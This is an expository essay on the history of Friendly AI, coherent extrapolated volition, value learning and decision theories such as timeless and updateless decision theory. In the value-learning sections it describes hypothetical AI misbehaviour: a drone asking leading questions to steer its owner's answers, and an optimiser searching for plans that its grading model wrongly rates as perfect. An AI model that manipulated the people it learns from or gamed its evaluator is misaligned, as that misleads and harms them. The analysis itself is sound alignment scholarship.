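In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI by its outward behaviour. Once an AI can make plans in the real world, its actions should benefit people and not harm them, however advanced it becomes. He ruled out designs that would work only while the AI had limited intelligence or believed something false, and assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

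He illustrated the ideal with a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters think that driving on the right causes fewer accidents, and the Sinisters think the same about the left. Both want fewer accidents, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, even if all its programmers had picked the wrong side.

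To get closer to this ideal, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its programmers' descriptions of its goals as evidence of what they meant. If a programmer made a mistake, the AI would have a reason to find and correct it, whereas an agent with a fixed utility function would have a reason to preserve it. He said much less about what the goals should be. He summarised them as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but added that this would make sense to other people and not to a young AI.

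He later regretted calling an AI's overall aim its "supergoal", meaning the goal from which its other goals derive. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he recalled that readers took the term as an invitation to search for one supremely good goal and kept sending him candidates.

Yudkowsky thought no such goal existed because human values are too varied, a claim he called complexity of value. The philosopher William Frankena had published a long list of things people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty and freedom. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, nobody could fit that list into one page of computer code. Each item would need its own definition, and many would need a way to tell the valuable form from a worthless imitation.

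In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined that human psychology contains 245 drives and that programmers copy only ten of them into an AI. The AI would then serve those ten at the expense of the other 235. For example, it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

The third text, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", appeared in shortened form as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In it Yudkowsky argued that the problem could be solved, but not by any simple design, and that an AI should learn human values in detail and inherit them before refining them. In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

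Yudkowsky's argument requires the boredom example because complexity alone does not make values fragile. A recipe with 20 ingredients may still produce a good meal if the cook leaves one out. The argument also requires an AI that pushes its remaining values to an extreme, so that nothing limits the damage from the missing one.

### The literal-minded genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm tested existing moral theories with a thought experiment. An all-powerful genie announces that it will return in 50 years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody will be able to change them. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone describes to it. Muehlhauser and Helm called the genie a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish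 folklore that does exactly what it is told.

| Principle given to the genie | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best moment |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground |
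| Never harm a human | Follow whatever definition of "harm" it received, or find that every option harms someone |

The third outcome arises because people's desires conflict, both with one another and with other people's, so changing the desires would be easier than building a world that satisfied them. Muehlhauser and Helm named more than a dozen moral theories that they had not tested, invited readers to try them, and did not claim that every theory would fail. The thought experiment is good evidence that none of the short principles they tested captures everything people care about. It is weaker evidence about real machines, because it assumes that the genie is literal-minded.

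Muehlhauser and Helm also drew on psychology to argue that people could not simply write down their values. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of faces, asked them to choose the more attractive one, then handed them the chosen photo and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photos. Few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

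In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" to only the right half of the brain of a patient whose two halves could no longer communicate. He stood up and walked away. When they asked him why, he answered using the left half, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

These experiments show that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that they lack stable values, since a man might reliably prefer certain faces without knowing why. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited studies in which a faint bad smell or a feeling of cleanliness changed moral judgements, but psychologists have since had trouble replicating some findings of this kind.

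One hopeful but speculative suggestion drew on brain research. People seem to have both a habit system, which repeats whatever worked before, and a planning system, which compares possible outcomes. If only the habit system makes people's choices inconsistent, researchers might one day be able to read a consistent utility function from the planning system. Even then, people might not endorse the values found there.

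### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people would want under better conditions. In his main example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds in whatever detail it needed and predict how their wishes would change if they:

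1. knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. thought faster or further. A person with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might see a much simpler one after another week of thought.
3. were more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
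4. had grown up further together, because people's values develop through living and arguing with others.

The AI would then look for wishes that people agreed on and act only on those. It would also keep track of how much it could trust its predictions. Yudkowsky used "spread" for uncertainty about what a person would want, "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI was supposed to ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

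Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement did not mean a simple majority. He gave no formula, but if each side's weight were its share of the population times the strength of its preference, a strength of 1 for the majority and 8 for the minority would give them weights of 60 and 80.

He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

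In a harder case, 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation and only 20% would care about fairness. The majority might support a rule that let anyone with a computer do anything they liked with it, including creating conscious minds and torturing them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from all later decisions. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and described his own impression that most people want to be better as "worthless reasoning".

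Yudkowsky nevertheless refused to add a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. He would allow at most an off switch, possibly controlled by a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This safeguard is weak because it relies on one person recognising a moral disaster in a future that Yudkowsky expected to contain something shocking even if everything went well.

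### Whose wishes count

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the people alive when the AI begins its work, who would decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers deserved no more say than other people. He tested this by imagining al-Qaeda members who were building a superintelligence, feared making a mistake, and asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they would have to recommend a procedure that might correct his errors and that he could also recommend to them. Yudkowsky concluded that both sides would choose to extrapolate everyone's wishes.

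The argument works only for people willing to set their own advantage aside. It also doesn't explain why the starting group should be all living humans rather than, say, all creatures that can suffer. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Others asked why the AI should not follow each person's wishes separately. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse, because separate individuals could not rewrite the rules that governed them all. A libertarian correspondent was still uncomfortable that a majority could coerce people, and Yudkowsky agreed that if libertarianism was correct, his design was wrong.

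*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the different problem that education can change what people want so much that the extrapolated person may have little in common with the real one. Its examples are a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief and a computer scientist who wonders how a simulated grid of cells will develop. Measuring the distance between the real and extrapolated person is a partial answer, since it gives remote future selves more power to object than to command, but someone still has to decide how much distance is too much.

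Within two days of writing the proposal, Yudkowsky corrected it, having realised that he had confused a starting procedure with a pleasant place to live. The procedure only had to find out what kind of AI people would want, and it could then replace itself with that AI. He therefore stopped treating his rules on how much agreement the AI needed before acting as fixed parts of the design, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also thought people would enjoy arguing about what CEV would choose so much that they would neglect the technical work, so he charged members of his SL4 mailing list $10 for 48 hours of such discussion.

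In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still wanted an AI to find what people would agree on after reflection and to write its successor accordingly. He denied that this amounted to declaring war on the rest of humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended the same general approach in 2012, but listed basic unanswered questions, including which method of extrapolation to use, how far people's values would converge, and whether an AI could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. The process might do harm if, for example, a sufficiently detailed model of a person were itself conscious.

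### Learning values from evidence

Daniel Dewey made the idea of learning values more precise in 2011, in a paper called "Learning What to Value". As *Value learning* explains, he argued against giving an advanced AI a reward signal to maximise, because it could find ways to increase the signal that had nothing to do with what its designers wanted. He proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

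Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)].

Here *h* is a possible history, meaning everything the agent does and observes, and *U* is a candidate utility function. The sum in brackets averages a history's value across all the candidates, weighted by each candidate's probability given the evidence in that history. The outer sum averages over the histories that might follow from the action.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the agent with the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting the sandwich at work and 0.4 to home. A correct delivery is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. The drone can also ask first, but the sandwich then gets a little cold, which reduces the value of a correct delivery to 9.

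| Action | If the owner wants it at work (0.6) | If the owner wants it at home (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the workplace | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fly to the home | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then deliver | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The drone asks, although nobody programmed it to value asking. An agent that was certain of its goal would gain nothing from the question.

The formula leaves open what counts as evidence about values, and a bad rule can give the agent a reason to manipulate its own learning. Suppose the drone treats any answer from its owner as true, asking carries no penalty, and a correct delivery is worth 10 at home but only 8 at work. An honest question has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" has an expected value of 10, so the drone asks that instead. A better rule would give no weight to an answer the drone had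 forced.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some kinds of value-learning agents have an incentive to steer their own values in one direction, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive.

Human behaviour is evidence of human values, but it is hard to interpret and does not cover situations nobody has faced. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that an AI should also infer values from other values. For instance, someone who cares about their children's health probably cares about the purity of a new medicine, even if they have never had to choose one. This would help only to the extent that people's values fit together rationally, and the experiment with the swapped photographs gives some reason to doubt that they do.

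### A parliament, a blend and a moral machine

Comparing utility functions is also a problem for Dewey's formula. If the drone cannot ask, it flies to the workplace, because 6 is more than 4. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but if someone does this to the "home" function, flying home becomes worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the drone goes there instead.

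The same difficulty affects people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, because the theories do not share a unit of value. In January 2009, Bostrom suggested a way around it on Overcoming Bias, as part of ongoing work with FHI's Toby Ord. He imagined a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result.

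Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with a probability of 60% would win every vote. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates believe an option with 60% of the votes has only a 60% chance of winning. Suppose there are two issues, the first worth 10 to the larger party and 1 to the smaller, and the second worth 1 to the larger and 10 to the smaller. If the parties vote against each other on both, the larger expects 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the smaller 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 10, and neither has to compare its numbers with the other's to see that it gains.

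The option with the most votes always wins, although the delegates believe otherwise. The model gives minority theories some influence without letting any theory win merely because it treats the stakes as enormous. But Bostrom did not specify how the delegates would bargain, and different bargaining rules could lead to different decisions.

Goertzel thought that CEV relied too much on guesses about imaginary people. His alternative, coherent aggregated volition, would combine the goals and beliefs people have now into a set that is consistent, reasonably compact, well supported by evidence, and close to what people actually think. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which he wrote with Joel Pitt, favours a version called coherent blended volition, in which people would help create a blend of their views that they could all recognise as including their own. The blend would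 be easier to check than the result of CEV, because people could look at it and object. It would also keep more of their present prejudices, which CEV was meant to let them outgrow.

Researchers in machine ethics had the more immediate aim of making near-future machines behave morally in their work. Michael and Susan Anderson and Chris Armen, for example, built a program that learned from sample cases how to balance a doctor's duties when a patient refuses treatment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats near-term ethics separately from the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence. One of its near-term examples is a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants more often, even though it receives no information about their race.

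Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that the methods used for a medical program, which doctors can overrule, or for a bank's software, which the bank can replace, would work for a machine nobody could correct. If programmers added moral rules as limits on its goals, the machine would look for a way round them. If they let it learn from examples, it might learn the wrong lesson, as in a story they repeated about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story is probably a legend, but neural networks do make mistakes of this kind.

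### Language models and the difference between knowing and caring

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake a smiley face for one. He later moved to designs in which the agent calculates utility from a learned model of the world, which makes it less likely to be satisfied by false signals.

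Language models have since provided evidence for part of Hibbard's reply. They can explain why a molecule shaped like a smile is not a happy person, and they can usually identify a plan to rewire everyone's brain as a terrible way to satisfy human desires. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this should count against MIRI's earlier position. He thought MIRI had expected it to be very hard to build a system that could judge outcomes roughly as well as a person, and that GPT-4 could already do so.

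Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the difficulty was making it act on that understanding. The written record supports them. In his essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky had argued that an accurate model of the world and great skill at planning do not determine an agent's goals.

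Yudkowsky's earlier work also gives Barnett some support. In 2001 he discussed the worry that an AI asked to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the solar system into computers. He replied that everyone in the audience could see this was unfriendly, and that if an AI fully understood how they knew this, design compromises might be unnecessary. At the time he treated understanding as a large part of the problem. Language models have made that part easier than most people expected in 2001, but they have not made human values simple, since the models learn those values from vast amounts of text and store them in billions of numbers.

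Some critics think an AI could not understand its programmers' intentions so well and still disregard them. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, considered an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip. He argued that such a machine would be incoherent, because it would know that its programmers had never wanted this. He expected it to notice the fault and probably make itself safer. The machine would be contradicting itself if its goal were to do what its programmers meant, but not if its goal were to maximise a measured level of dopamine, because knowing that they disapproved would not change that goal.

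Developers could try to close the gap by using a language model's judgement as the goal. An AI would propose plans, the model would grade them, and the AI would carry out the highest-graded one. Suppose the model wrongly gives a perfect grade to one bad plan in a million. A person who submits a hundred plans will almost certainly never see the error. An AI that searches ten million will find about ten such plans on average, and if no good plan gets a perfect grade, it will choose one of the bad ones.

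## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted or copied

An AI with good goals also needs a reliable way to choose actions that serve them. In February 2011, Singularity Institute staff told Karnofsky that decision theory was part of the groundwork for a friendly AI. They wanted to know how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* mentions "reflective decision theory" as a possible foundation for such systems.

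Philosophers had developed the standard theories mainly for people, whose choices are hard to foresee. An AI is a program, so anyone with its code can run it on a given input and see what it will do, or make a thousand copies that will do the same thing. An AI that could rewrite itself would also replace any decision rule that it expected to do badly, so its designers would need to know which rule it would end up with.

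### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about prediction, which Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, described it as a game with a superintelligent Predictor. You may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The Predictor has already left, and you have watched it predict correctly in a thousand earlier games.

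The two standard theories interpret P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action, in different ways. Evidential decision theorists treat the action as news, and ask how likely each outcome is for someone who has just learned that they will take it. If the Predictor is right with probability *p*, the expected values are

- one box: *p* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000.

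Taking one box and taking both have equal expected value when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005. An evidential agent therefore takes one box if the Predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the expected value is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it would cause, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If *q* is your probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a causal agent takes both.

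In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents usually leave with a million dollars and causal agents with a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal theorists, argued in 1978 that this does not count against causal theory, because if someone good at predicting behaviour pays people to be irrational, irrational people will end up richer.

Evidential theory seems to go wrong in a different puzzle, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so an evidential agent appears to have a reason to quit, even though quitting would not protect anyone. Because smoking actually does cause cancer, Yudkowsky used an invented case about chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses.

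| | Chance of death if you chew gum | Chance of death if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| You have the gene | 89% | 99% |
| You don't have the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers everyone's risk of death, but people with the gene are much more likely to chew it. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with 15% of non-chewers. (Yudkowsky gave overall rates of 90% and 10%, but no mix of the figures in his table can produce them.) An evidential agent who goes by the overall rates avoids gum and so raises its own risk of death.

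Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by making people crave gum, you get the bad news when you notice the craving, and you learn nothing more from chewing. But according to Yudkowsky, people who use this defence believe it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### What an agent would want to commit to

Many people want to take one box and chew the gum. Nozick later suggested that such people give some weight to each theory. Yudkowsky thought they were following a consistent third principle, and he devised a puzzle, Newcomb's Soda, to distinguish between the two explanations.

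In this puzzle, you drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The first gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns you a million dollars. The second gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns you nothing. You then choose an ice cream and get an extra $1,000 if you eat vanilla. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

An evidential agent chooses chocolate, because the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem at 90% accuracy, $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. If it could commit itself before drinking the soda, however, its choice would give no evidence about which soda it would get. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so it would commit to vanilla. A causal agent has a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem. Before the Predictor makes its prediction, the agent would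 commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the Predictor to fill that box.

Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, although one had first said chocolate. The three made the choices they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Nozick's mixture of theories can't explain their answers, because the sums at stake are the same in both puzzles. But the answers of four friends are very weak evidence about how people reason, and even weaker evidence about how they ought to reason.

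Yudkowsky's main argument was about self-modification. He called an agent reflectively inconsistent if it would rather have a different decision procedure. An AI that follows causal decision theory and expects to meet the Predictor next week can keep its code and get $1,000, or add an exception for Newcomb's problem and get $1,000,000. It would follow causal decision theory in adding the exception, and so would not remain a causal agent for long.

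An agent that uses causal decision theory and can rewrite its own code would change itself to take one box if the prediction is made after the rewrite, but both boxes if it was made before, because the rewrite can only affect later predictions. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, called the result a "crippled and inelegant" version of his own theory.

An agent's wish to change its decision procedure does not always count against that procedure. Suppose a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Anyone who usually thinks about consequences would want to switch to alphabetical order, but it is still a bad way to make decisions. Yudkowsky therefore considered only "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides, not how it decides. He counted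 Newcomb's problem as fair because the Predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky based his alternative on an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. If you see that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows, although neither has affected the other. You could know everything about how both machines work and still be unsure of both displays until you did the multiplication. Yudkowsky concluded that a causal diagram should include a point for the unknown answer, with an arrow to each display.

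An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation. In timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as if it controlled that result everywhere the calculation takes place:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation. Include a point for the output of your own decision procedure, with arrows to every copy or simulation of it.
2. Fill in what you already know, including the state from which your procedure started.
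3. For each possible output, set that point to the output and calculate the expected utility of what follows. Leave unchanged anything that the output does not influence.
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor worked out what the agent's decision procedure would return, so arrows run from the procedure's output to both the agent's action and the contents of box B. Setting the output to "one box" gives $1,000,000, and setting it to "both boxes" gives $1,000. In the gum case, the output has no influence on the gene, so the agent chews the gum.

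Timeless agents can also cooperate with copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 6. A causal agent defects because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other player does, so two causal agents get 1 each. Two copies of a timeless agent know that they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 5 each or 1 each, and they cooperate. MIRI later studied how programs that are not copies might cooperate by proving facts about each other's code.

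Yudkowsky never completed the formal theory. He admitted that he did not know how to draw the diagram when one program reasons about another without simulating it exactly. He also accepted that no experiment could decide between the theories, because they make the same predictions about what follows the action the agent takes and differ over what would have happened if it had chosen something else. If the agent is a fixed program, it could not have chosen anything else, so a timeless agent has to imagine its program returning an answer that it does not return. Yudkowsky defended this by arguing that the agent does not yet know which of the imagined answers are impossible.

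### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, who did not work for any of the institutes, published a competing theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before Yudkowsky had explained his. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some of his own. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory.

Dai asked readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision procedure. It has access to its own source code, *S*, and to an input, *X*, which contains all its memories and observations. It has to return an output, *Y*, by these steps:

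1. Start with a list of programs that might describe the universe, and a utility function over the ways they could run.
2. Find every place where one of these programs runs *S* on the input *X*, or runs something logically equivalent.
3. For each possible *Y*, estimate how all the programs would run if *S* returned *Y*.
4. Return the *Y* with the highest expected utility across the whole list.

A conventional agent uses its observations to rule out some universes, then chooses the best action for the rest. Dai's agent does not rule any out, but in practice it can ignore most of them, because its answer makes no difference in a universe that never runs *S* on this input.

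An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and scores more for confident correct predictions. The best rule is to assign red a probability equal to the proportion of red balls left, which is 5/10 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. The AI behaves as if it had updated, although it has only chosen the best output for each possible input.

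The two approaches diverge in a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong earlier in 2009. Omega, a completely honest being and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You know nothing about this until Omega appears, explains the rules and tells you that the coin landed tails.

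Paying now only loses you money. But before the toss, being someone who pays was worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. Omega does not have to be perfect. If its predictions are right with probability *p*, payers expect 5,000 × *p* − 50 and refusers expect 5,000 × (1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy whenever *p* is above 50.5%.

A timeless agent refuses to pay because it already takes as given that the coin landed tails when it compares outputs. An updateless agent pays because it still counts the universe where the coin landed heads.

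| | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum | Dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Chew | Defect | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Avoid gum, unless the tickle defence works | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Timeless | One box | Chew | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless | One box | Chew | Cooperate | Pay |

Nesov's readers disagreed about whether paying was sensible. One compared it to repaying a friend who buys you a $100 lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10,000, then asks for the money back after it loses. Most people would repay the friend, but another reader pointed out that this would partly be an investment in the friendship. Someone else proposed a more extreme version, in which Omega asks you to murder 15 people and would have explained how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed the other way.

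Another objection involves "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's amounts, if you might meet either one, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. An updateless agent therefore has to estimate how likely each kind of predictor was before it met one. This is a serious practical difficulty, because the agent can't simply start from what it now knows.

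In February 2010 Dai corrected a flaw in his theory. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. If each copy considers only its own input, it has no reason to prefer either letter. In the corrected version, the agent chooses a whole policy, such as "A for input 1, B for input 2", and then looks up the answer for its input.

Most of this work came from people outside the institutes. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) had already argued that a choice can be a means to something it does not cause, and that this is a reason to take one box. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, later turned Dai's idea into a short program that searches for proofs about the results of its own output. His *Another attempt to explain UDT* summed up the theory as "You're all your copies at once." Outside LessWrong, a philosopher named Korff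 had thought of a case similar to counterfactual mugging by 2007, as one of Nesov's readers found.

### Sleeping Beauty and anthropic decision theory

Before founding FHI, Bostrom had studied how people should reason when their own existence affects what they can observe, and FHI approached the subject from that direction. Its paper on the anthropic shadow was part of the same line of work. Sandberg recalls that these ideas offered a "tantalizing hope" of reducing uncertainty about unprecedented events, but were philosophically controversial.

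The standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

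FHI's Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory in 2011. He set the probability question aside and asked directly what Beauty should do. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay £*x* for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell her awakenings apart, so she makes the same choice every time. If she wants the largest total gain, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2 × (1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

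and she should buy at any price below about 67 pence. If she wants the largest average gain per awakening, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she should pay no more than 50 pence. Both calculations give the coin its ordinary probability of ½, and the difference comes from what Beauty values.

The example also shows why betting can't settle the argument between halfers and thirders. A thirder who thinks only about the ticket in front of her gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she will pay up to 67 pence. A halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2, but she will also pay up to 67 pence if she remembers that tails means buying two tickets.

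Armstrong's method is close to Dai's, and anthropic puzzles first led Dai to updateless reasoning. Armstrong's method works well when Beauty's aims are clear. It is less helpful to someone who doesn't know whether to care about the total or the average, because they must now answer a question about values instead of one about probability.

### Cambridge and evidential theory

Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, had written about Newcomb's problem since the 1980s, long before he was involved with AI risk. He defended evidential theory and argued that people's concept of causation comes from their experience of deciding what to do. If he was right, causal theorists can't treat facts about causes as more basic than decision-making and use them to settle how people should decide. Price and another Cambridge philosopher, Arif Ahmed, also argued that realistic versions of the smoking lesion do not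 count against evidential theory, because the theory gives the wrong answer only under very unusual conditions.

The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that you should never choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed objected that any good reason for this principle also supports applying it to a series of choices, and that agents who follow causal decision theory then break it. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal theory, discusses the objection in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

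In an invented example, Box A holds only $40 and the Predictor is 90% accurate. After choosing your boxes but before opening them, you must bet on whether the Predictor was right. If you back the Predictor, you win $25 if it was right and lose $75 if it was wrong. If you bet against it, you lose $25 if it was right and win $75 if it was wrong. A causal agent who expects to take both boxes does so, and then backs the Predictor.

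| | If box B is empty | If box B holds $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, back the Predictor | $65 | $999,965 |
| Take one box, bet against the Predictor | $75 | $999,975 |

The second row is $10 better whatever is in box B, which is the kind of reason causal theorists give for taking both boxes. They can reply that nobody chooses the whole series at once, and that each choice was right when the agent made it. That reply is consistent, but it makes the original argument for taking both boxes seem less like common sense.

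A related difficulty is what an agent should believe about its own future choice. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Predictor has filled box B in 63 out of 100 games. A causal agent who treats this as the chance that box B is full will add a $100 bet that pays $500 if it is, because the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215. But the agent is about to take both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and the agent loses $100. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to predict its own decision before making it. In May 2015, MIRI helped organise a conference at Cambridge on self-prediction in decision theory and AI, attended by MIRI researchers and academic philosophers.

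### Reception by philosophers

For several years, philosophers had very little to read about timeless decision theory. In August 2009, a reader of Dai's post complained that people were discussing the theory as though it were real, although Yudkowsky had not published it. Yudkowsky summarised the main ideas within days, but said that a proper account would need a small book and that he was not sure writing one was the best use of his time. The Singularity Institute itself published his long paper on the theory in 2010.

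In late 2011, a supporter defending the institute on LessWrong reported that Chalmers considered the decision theory work a major advance and was frustrated that nobody had done more to tell academic philosophers about it. The report is second-hand and from a partisan source, so it is only modest evidence of what Chalmers thought. By 2012, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it would help people build an unfriendly AI as much as a friendly one.

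After 2013, MIRI turned to gaps in the formal theory. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, examines how an agent could reason about what would happen if its program returned an output that it logically cannot return. One of the attempts is based on causal diagrams and the other on searching for proofs.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's director, released a paper for academic readers on functional decision theory, which combined the earlier ideas. An agent following the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended each option, and picks the option with the best result. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his comments as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors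 rejected it. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, and he complained that it left out similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

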